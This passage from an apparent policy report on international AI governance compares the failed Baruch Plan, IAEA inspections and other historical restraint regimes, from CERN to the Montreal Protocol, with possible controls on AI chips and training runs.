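The two sides moved somewhat closer during the year. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By autumn a scientific adviser was warning Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspectors, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko then accepted that these inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote.

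On 30 December, the commission voted 10-0 for a report based on Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a "dead letter" by early 1947. A delegate noted in a UN Security Council debate that by 1948 a majority of the commission supported an American proposal to suspend its work.

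### Competing explanations of the failure

Stalin may never have intended to accept any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an interested party speaking long after the events, but the crash programme supports his account. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the American government had also lost hope of an agreement, and that both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

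The American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of uranium deposits, which would have revealed Soviet resources, and possibly targets for an attack, while the United States gave up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. China could raise much the same objection to an AI agreement that began by registering its chips and left American concessions for later.

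Baruch's diplomacy was another problem. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* complained in December 1946 that he treated the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage. His insistence on removing the veto may also have been pointless. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that the veto would matter little once a great power had broken the treaty, since the others would be free to respond without the Security Council, by war if necessary. This criticism seems right, because punishing a great power would be just as dangerous without the veto, even if it were easier to authorise.

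American officials also expected to keep their lead. Groves thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The officials had overestimated how long control of a scarce resource would hold a rival back, and Americans could make the same mistake with chips.

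Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes might have been enough to make the plan fail. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved it, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. AI today is closer to that equality, since the United States and China both have laboratories at or near the frontier. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. It is therefore weak evidence that international control of AI must fail, but stronger evidence that agreeing on the danger is not enough to achieve such control.

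### Separate programmes, then inspectors

Without an agreement, each country built its own weapons. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Some Americans had wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted Baruch's plan.

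The idea of an international agency returned in a weaker form in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed a body to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. A year later the UN General Assembly unanimously supported its creation. According to Physics Today's *Atoms for peace proposal*, the Soviet bloc voted in favour even after losing an amendment that would have put the agency under the Security Council. The United States offered the agency 100 kilograms of reactor fuel, and foreign scientists would get training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It had no monopoly, and states kept the enrichment plants and reactors that the consultants had wanted to take from them.

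The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors gained a much larger role through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons but commits them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states belong, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

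Inspection works rather like auditing a warehouse. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900, ships 850 and ends with 245, then 5 kg is missing. This may be due to theft or imprecise measurement. Between visits, the agency uses cameras and tamper-evident seals to show whether anyone has moved anything.

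The agency works towards these goals:

| Material | Amount that could make one bomb | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

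A well-prepared state could therefore turn the most dangerous materials into bomb parts before the inspectors were due to notice the loss. The goals make more sense for a state that needs several bombs or still has to design one.

Large plutonium plants are hard to audit. One that separates 8,000 kg a year, with a measurement error of 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Auditors of AI chips would have the same problem with the small share of work they could not confirm.

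Even so, inspection has needed far fewer people than the consultants feared. A few hundred inspectors cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Most of these are much simpler to check than a diffusion plant. In a power reactor, for example, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

### How well the system has worked

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ten states have built them, and nine still have them. The other, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

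Four states built their first bomb after the treaty took effect: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Of these, only North Korea had joined the treaty before building its bomb. Several other states, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya, stopped before building one.

This record is better than the consultants would have predicted, since they called the chances of safety "hopeless" if nations kept the dangerous activities. Inspections were only part of the reason. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection and gave up their programmes under American pressure. Sweden gave up its programme for other reasons, including cost. Argentina and Brazil are perhaps the most encouraging case for AI, because the two rivals set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, though neither had a bomb to give up.

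The treaty did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. An AI treaty on this model would stop newcomers but would not pause frontier development, because American and Chinese companies would continue.

Iraq was a member in good standing of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear complex about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same complex that inspectors had no practical way to enter. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol. States that accept it declare more of their activities,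 admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take samples to test for traces of nuclear work.

Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration about its plutonium, but governments failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 it told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but their samples indicated that it had done so more than once. In 1993 it refused them access to two suspected waste sites. Governments then negotiated a freeze, which later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after it had turned the inspectors away. It now has perhaps 50 warheads.

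**Iran** concealed an enrichment plant until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. It accepted strict limits in 2015, but began to exceed them after the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the agency's measure was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites.

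Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November 2026 that Iran had still not let inspectors back into those sites. The agency aims to detect any loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had been without access for 17 months. Another war, which began on 28 February 2026, also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

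The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replies that critics are blaming the victim for the disruption of inspections, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

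Iran's excuse is convenient, but a country under threat of attack does have a reason to hide its sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended the inspections that would have shown what remained. If an AI agreement allowed air strikes on data centres, inspectors might likewise lose track of the surviving chips just when other governments most needed to know where they were.

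### Nuclear material and chips

Like uranium, chips are physical, scarce in their most useful forms and necessary for the dangerous activity. In 1946 the consultants could say that there would be no bomb without uranium, and frontier AI currently needs large numbers of advanced chips. Many countries have uranium deposits, but very few have factories for the best chips.

The plutonium bomb of 1945 used about 6 kg of plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's threshold is still 8 kg, because the physics has not changed. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls by a factor of roughly three to six every year. If inspectors today had to find groups of 1,000 chips to prevent a training run, after three years of sixfold annual gains they would have to find groups of about five to prevent the same run.

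Inspectors can also learn more about intended use from nuclear material than from chips. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, and an inspector with a radiation detector can tell them apart. A swab from a wall can reveal secret enrichment years later. Inspectors cannot determine a chip's purpose or past work in this way. Chips can also be reused, whereas the plutonium in a bomb can be exploded only once. A thief could also make copies of a stolen model, which is not possible with a stolen bomb.

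A nuclear test is much easier to detect than a training run. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, while training produces heat and uses electricity, as many lawful computing jobs do. But this advantage is of limited use for prevention, because a test comes at the end of a weapons programme. South Africa built its bombs without a confirmed test, and by the time North Korea tested one in 2006, prevention had already failed. Nuclear inspectors therefore look for fissile material, much as AI inspectors would have to look for chips.

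In 1946 the American government owned the plants it was offering to give up. Private companies own most of the frontier AI industry, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI already has great economic value, while the value of atomic energy was still uncertain. An exclusive consortium would therefore have to take more valuable assets from more owners. Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection, since the agency's inspectors already work in privately owned nuclear plants in countries such as Japan and have rules for protecting commercial secrets.

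The rewards for cheating may be the biggest difference between atomic energy and AI. Baruch assumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. Governments tolerated late detection in North Korea because a few bombs did not let it dominate anyone. If a state used a secret lead in AI to gain a larger one, other governments might discover it too late to respond.

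Experience has given mixed support to the consultants' argument for a research monopoly. The agency's inspectors have not done weapons research of their own, and missing a new technology has not been their main problem. Iraq's secret programme relied heavily on an enrichment method that the Manhattan Project had used in the 1940s, and the inspectors missed it because they lacked access and information. AI methods change much faster than uranium enrichment methods, so AI inspectors would need more help from people who work at the frontier. In a long pause, though, even a consortium's own scientists would gradually lose their experience of frontier work.

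## Joint laboratories, research moratoria and bans in other fields

The Atomic Development Authority was never established, so nobody knows whether its members would have obeyed it. Governments and scientists have put other arrangements into effect, some pooling research or technology in one international body and others restricting it without such a body. They can be compared by what they restricted, who could check compliance, what a defector lost, and what happened.

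### CERN's rules for its members

The "CERN for AI" proposals take their name from CERN, but its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) places hardly any limits on what member states do at home. It confines the laboratory to basic research on high-energy particles and related subjects, bars it from military work, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules do not apply to the members' own programmes. Britain and France were founding members, and while they belonged to CERN, Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb and France its first atomic bomb.

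CERN's members also remained free to build their own accelerators, which drive particles to high energies. In the 1960s Britain, France, Italy and West Germany all ran large ones. CERN, rather than its members, must try to avoid duplicating work that national laboratories are already doing.

There was therefore very little to check. A member's main duty is to pay. If it falls more than about two years behind, it loses its vote, and a two-thirds majority can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. A member may withhold any information it considers important to its security. It can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

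CERN changed what its members built, but only by offering them better accelerators. Britain closed its two national particle physics accelerators in the late 1970s, largely to concentrate its spending on CERN's bigger machines. Cost had a similar effect in the United States, where Congress cancelled an accelerator more powerful than any of CERN's in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN ended up with the most powerful collider in the world, although other countries were free to build a larger one.

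Cost has not yet had this effect on frontier AI, and the rewards also differ from those in particle physics. A country that lets CERN discover a particle first loses only some prestige, so it has little reason to build a secret accelerator. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concludes from the unusual history of CERN and of particle physics that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work.

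Access to the laboratory has also been weak leverage. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which was never a member, in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russian physicists lost their place in the experiments, but the war continued. That loss was unlikely to outweigh a government's military aims, and the same may be true of losing access to an AI consortium.

CERN requires the approval of two-thirds of all its members, instead of the usual simple majority, to start a new programme such as a larger accelerator. A similar rule would suit a consortium that meant to restrain itself. But CERN's requirement to publish its results would be harmful during a pause, because it would spread better training methods.

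### Intelsat and its competitors

Intelsat came closer to restricting its members. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a single global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States dominated it at first, with 60.1% of the votes. A limit on new members' votes guaranteed that the American share would stay at or above 50.5%. Comsat, a private company created by the US government for the purpose, managed the system. In return for their money, members got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent.

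Intelsat's founders disagreed about whether members could also have satellites of their own. Schwartz (1986) explains in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* that the negotiators of 1964 avoided the problem by mentioning a single system in the preamble, giving one another verbal assurances and agreeing to return to the subject in five years. The United States then asked for a binding promise that members would not build, join or use any other satellites for international public telecommunications. A group of countries led by France refused because they thought too many of Intelsat's contracts went to American firms and did not want to depend on a monopoly for their communications.

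The 1971 compromise was much weaker than the American proposal. Under the treaty text (United Nations, 1981), a member planning a separate international system for public use had to share information about it and consult the other members. The system had to be technically compatible with Intelsat's and avoid "significant economic harm" to it. The other members had six months to give their findings, which were only recommendations. Satellites solely for national security were exempt. The members could treat a country that broke its obligations as having withdrawn. But any country could withdraw on three months' notice, so expulsion was little threat to one that already wanted to leave.

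Members could detect every rival system in advance, because a communications satellite needs a rocket launch, a known orbit and a radio signal. They did not object to these systems. By the mid-1980s, according to Schwartz, they had reviewed six separate international systems and found that none would do significant harm. The first, approved in 1974, was an American service for ships. Later ones included a European network backed by 22 countries, an Arab network, and Algeria's use of the Soviet system.

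Two members, France and West Germany, did have to accept a real restriction. They designed a pair of satellites, Symphonie, to compete with Intelsat, but the European rocket meant to carry them failed. NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 under a contract that allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended the hope of a commercial rival, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The United States had also told European governments in 1971 that it would launch a regional satellite if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved. Under the treaty the members' findings were only advice, but a country without its own rocket could not ignore them.

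American control of rockets therefore held members back far more than Intelsat's rules did. This is an encouraging precedent for controlling AI through chips, but American control did not last. The United States found it hard to apply the policy to some allies and not others. A declassified American memo in the National Archives warned that if the United States launched an independent satellite for Canada, there would be "no way to deny" the same help to the Europeans. European governments decided in 1973 to build their own rocket, Ariane, partly because they could not rely on American launches, and it first flew in 1979. By 1986 Intelsat itself was booking flights on Ariane because launches on the American space shuttle were in doubt (Los Angeles Times, 1986). China's growing chip industry could end American leverage in much the same way.

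The United States eventually gave up on the single system too. After five American companies applied to run international satellites, Reagan (1984) determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest". His officials wanted to keep the new systems off the public telephone networks to protect Intelsat's income, but accepted that no such rule could be "air-tight", according to a regulatory text reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA. Fibre-optic cables, which the satellite treaty did not restrict, took much of the remaining telephone business in the 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

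Forethought reasonably counts the early years as a success, since Intelsat quickly built a global network and had a near-monopoly for over a decade. But Intelsat's main purpose was to build the network. Restraining members was secondary and depended on the support of the most powerful member, which withdrew that support when its own companies wanted to compete. Intelsat sets no precedent for the ban and trade penalties in Forethought's later plan for AI.

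### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research without an international body. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the dangers. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

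No authority enforced the request, and nobody ever found a serious violation. The technique was about a year old, and few laboratories had mastered it. The request was also narrow, so most biologists could continue with other work. Academic biologists gain little from an experiment they don't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach to their peers. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a training method for years without publishing it.

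The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained on hold.

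In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. A university that broke them could lose its federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval. He lost grants and had to give up an administrative post.

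Companies had no grants to lose, but many said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills that would have required them to, but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, including commercial ones.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how much this gap could matter. A Harvard team wanted to use the natural human gene, for which the guidelines required the highest level of containment. In 1978 the researchers flew to a military laboratory in England that met this requirement, but their experiment failed. That September Genentech, a two-year-old company, announced that it had succeeded. It had assembled the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, so the containment rules were much less of an obstacle, and as a company it was not bound by them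 anyway.

From the late 1970s, NIH relaxed the guidelines as experiments accumulated without an accident. The restraint had allowed time to assess the risks, and the results were reassuring. Asilomar is therefore a good model for a short pause with a clear purpose, but it is weak evidence on whether restraint would have lasted if the research had proved both dangerous and very profitable.

### Dangerous viruses and edited embryos

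The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a virus more harmful or more contagious in order to study it. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It also asked researchers who were already funded to pause this work voluntarily. NIH could check compliance fairly well because it read the proposals and received the progress reports. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and officials later let roughly half of them continue. In December 2017 the government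 replaced the pause with a review of each proposal.

The rule bound only laboratories that received American money, and its definition did not always make clear which of their experiments it covered. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause applied to coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It allowed them on the condition that the group stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, which the group disputed. In January 2025, long after the pause had ended, the American government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

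An AI regulator would face similar difficulties with a limit on capabilities. Withholding public funding would also be less effective in AI, since the leading companies pay for their own training runs. In May 2025, the US again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and this time President Trump also ordered officials to draw up a strategy for research done without federal funding.

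Editing the DNA of a human embryo, known as germline editing, changes what its descendants inherit. By 2018 many countries banned doctors from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China had guidelines against it, but they set no clear penalty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV.

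Hospital ethics committees should have caught this, but Chinese investigators found that He's team had forged the approval. Several foreign scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy but did not raise the alarm publicly. A journalist discovered the project through an online clinical trial register just before the announcement. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and confirmed that a third child had been born.

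He Jiankui's punishment was severe and probably discouraged imitators, and China made such experiments a crime in 2021. But both came after the births, which could not be undone. The experiment had required only a small team, ordinary equipment, a few willing couples and a false document. A group that could train a dangerous model on a few hidden chips would be equally hard to stop in advance, and unlike He Jiankui, it might not want to announce its success.

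### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but lets them keep germs and toxins for vaccines and other peaceful work, in types and amounts that such work justifies. Whether a laboratory breaks the rules can therefore depend on its owner's intentions, the difficulty that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had seen in 1946.

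The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped negotiate the convention and signed it, while secretly expanding its own programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them used recombinant DNA techniques to try to make bacteria more resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do.

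In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could inspect the site. Other governments became confident that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, defected to Britain in October 1989. The convention had been in force for more than 14 years by then.

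This gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders expose a secret government programme. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people over those 14 years, there was one decisive defection in 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff would have a 0.07% chance of being exposed in a given year, compared with 87% under the earlier assumption that each staff member has a 1% yearly chance of exposing it. The Soviet rate is probably near the low end, because the country was unusually closed and punished disloyalty harshly, but it is still a reason not to rely on whistleblowers in an authoritarian state.

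The violation had no formal consequences. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leaders mostly in private, to avoid endangering other arms talks or weakening Mikhail Gorbachev at home. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia later refused to open its military biological sites to foreign visitors, so doubts remained.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control would predict this result, since a laboratory is one of the hardest places to reveal a violation without revealing much else.

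The Biological Weapons Convention may have had some influence on undecided countries, and it made biological weapons harder to defend in public. But most governments doubted that the weapons were very useful. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. Many governments would find a lead in AI much more attractive.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Battleships were much easier to monitor. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington limiting their capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States a total of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the navies agreed to build none for ten years, with a few exceptions.

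The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors or penalties, but a battleship took several years to build in plain view. If a government cheated, the others could notice long before its ship was finished and start building their own. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the limits on capital ships mostly held until they expired at the end of 1936.

Competition moved to cruisers, which the 1922 treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit in number. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, and all five navies now started building ships up to the limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on numbers. Britain, the United States and Japan set totals for cruisers in 1930, but France and Italy stayed outside that part of the agreement.

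Small violations were harder to see than whole ships. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but Italy suffered no penalty.

A limit on pretraining could push AI companies towards reinforcement learning in the same way, and a compute threshold could lead them to build many models just below it. The naval powers had years to notice the shift and negotiate over it. They also had a stable unit of measurement, because a ton of warship had about the same military value in 1930 as in 1922.

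The fixed ratio eventually helped break the agreement. Japan had accepted three-fifths of the American total partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers still considered the ratio an insult, and their influence grew. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. A US-China agreement that locked in today's ratio of computing power would probably cause similar resentment.

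### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these restrictions covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer and replacements improved, governments tightened this to a nearly complete ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing countries.

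The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading the chemicals it restricts, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. A country that refused to join would therefore lose foreign markets and suppliers, and gain little by attracting factories from countries that had joined. Developing countries that joined received money to change their equipment. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, and world production and use of the restricted chemicals have fallen by about 99%.

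Barrett, in his work on self-enforcing treaties, gives much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade measures, but governments also had unusually good reasons to comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. On the agency's figures, even a cut by the United States alone would have been well worth making, so its situation was far from a prisoner's dilemma. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also expected to sell the replacements.

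Frontier AI has only partial replacements. Specialised systems could do some of the same work in medicine or engineering, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted a general lead over its rivals. The protocol also encouraged companies to look for alternatives and did not require anyone to stop research, whereas an AI pause would have to restrict the search for better methods.

The trade measures were never tested against a great power determined to stay out. The closest case was Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline while its economy was in crisis. Other members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its CFC factories, which shut by the end of 2000. This worked because Russia was short of money and did not see CFCs as a source of power.

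In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

The factories could not hide the gas they released into the atmosphere, and foreign scientists could measure it without China's permission. Even so, the first public report came about six years after the violation began. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. The violators were also private firms breaking Chinese law, so the government had strong reason to help once it knew.

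### What made restraint last

| Case | What the rules restricted | Who could check | What a defector lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Almost nothing that members did at home | Nobody needed to | Its vote or its membership | Members kept their own accelerators, and closed some to save money |
| Intelsat | Separate satellites for international public use, loosely | Any member | Membership, and perhaps an American launch | Members rejected no rival system; competitors grew |
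| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two kinds of experiment | Other scientists, through publications | Reputation | It held for seven months, then gave way to safety rules |
| Gain-of-function pause | New US funding for some virus experiments | The funding agency | Grants | Many funded projects stopped; others got exemptions |
| Germline editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Ethics committees and hospitals | Career, and in He's case liberty | A small team broke the rules before anyone intervened |
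| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Foreign intelligence, with no inspectors | Nothing certain | A huge Soviet programme stayed hidden for years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Capital ships | Spies and newspapers | The restraint of its rivals | It held for about 14 years; competition moved to cruisers |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Governments, and scientists measuring the air | Trade, and aid for poorer countries | Production fell by about 99% |

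Restraint lasted longest where outsiders could see violations without asking permission and where the parties had little to gain by cheating. The Montreal Protocol met both conditions. The naval powers could see one another's battleships but still wanted to compete, so they competed with other types of ships. The Soviet government could hide its biological weapons and believed it had something to gain from them. Visibility was not enough at Intelsat because members could see rival satellites but did not much want to stop them.

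Large declared data centres are the part of frontier AI most like battleships, because they are hard to hide. Hidden clusters and research on better methods are easier to conceal, as the Soviet laboratories were. If this comparison is right, governments could probably limit the largest training runs for some years, while competition moved to activities they could not see or had not thought to restrict.

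None of the eight cases combined a joint laboratory with a ban on the same research elsewhere. CERN and Intelsat pooled work without a firm prohibition, and the other six restricted an activity without pooling it. The Baruch Plan would have done both, but it never took effect. These cases therefore provide some evidence about pooling and restriction separately, but none about how they would work together in an exclusive consortium.

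Eight cases are also very few, and they differ in so many ways that several explanations fit them equally well. People who write about restraint choose these examples because their outcomes are famous, and nobody has a full list of the moratoria and treaties that scientists and governments have tried. A different selection, such as one with more treaties on nuclear testing or chemical weapons, might make inspections look more important. Luck also played a part, since Asilomar would have a different reputation if an early recombinant DNA experiment had caused an epidemic.

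These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because none of the technologies sped up its own development. A better battleship did not help to design the next one, so governments could take their time. They took eight years to agree on limits for cruisers, and scientists took about six to report the illegal CFC-11. Over six years, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of between 729 and 46,656 at the estimated rates of progress.
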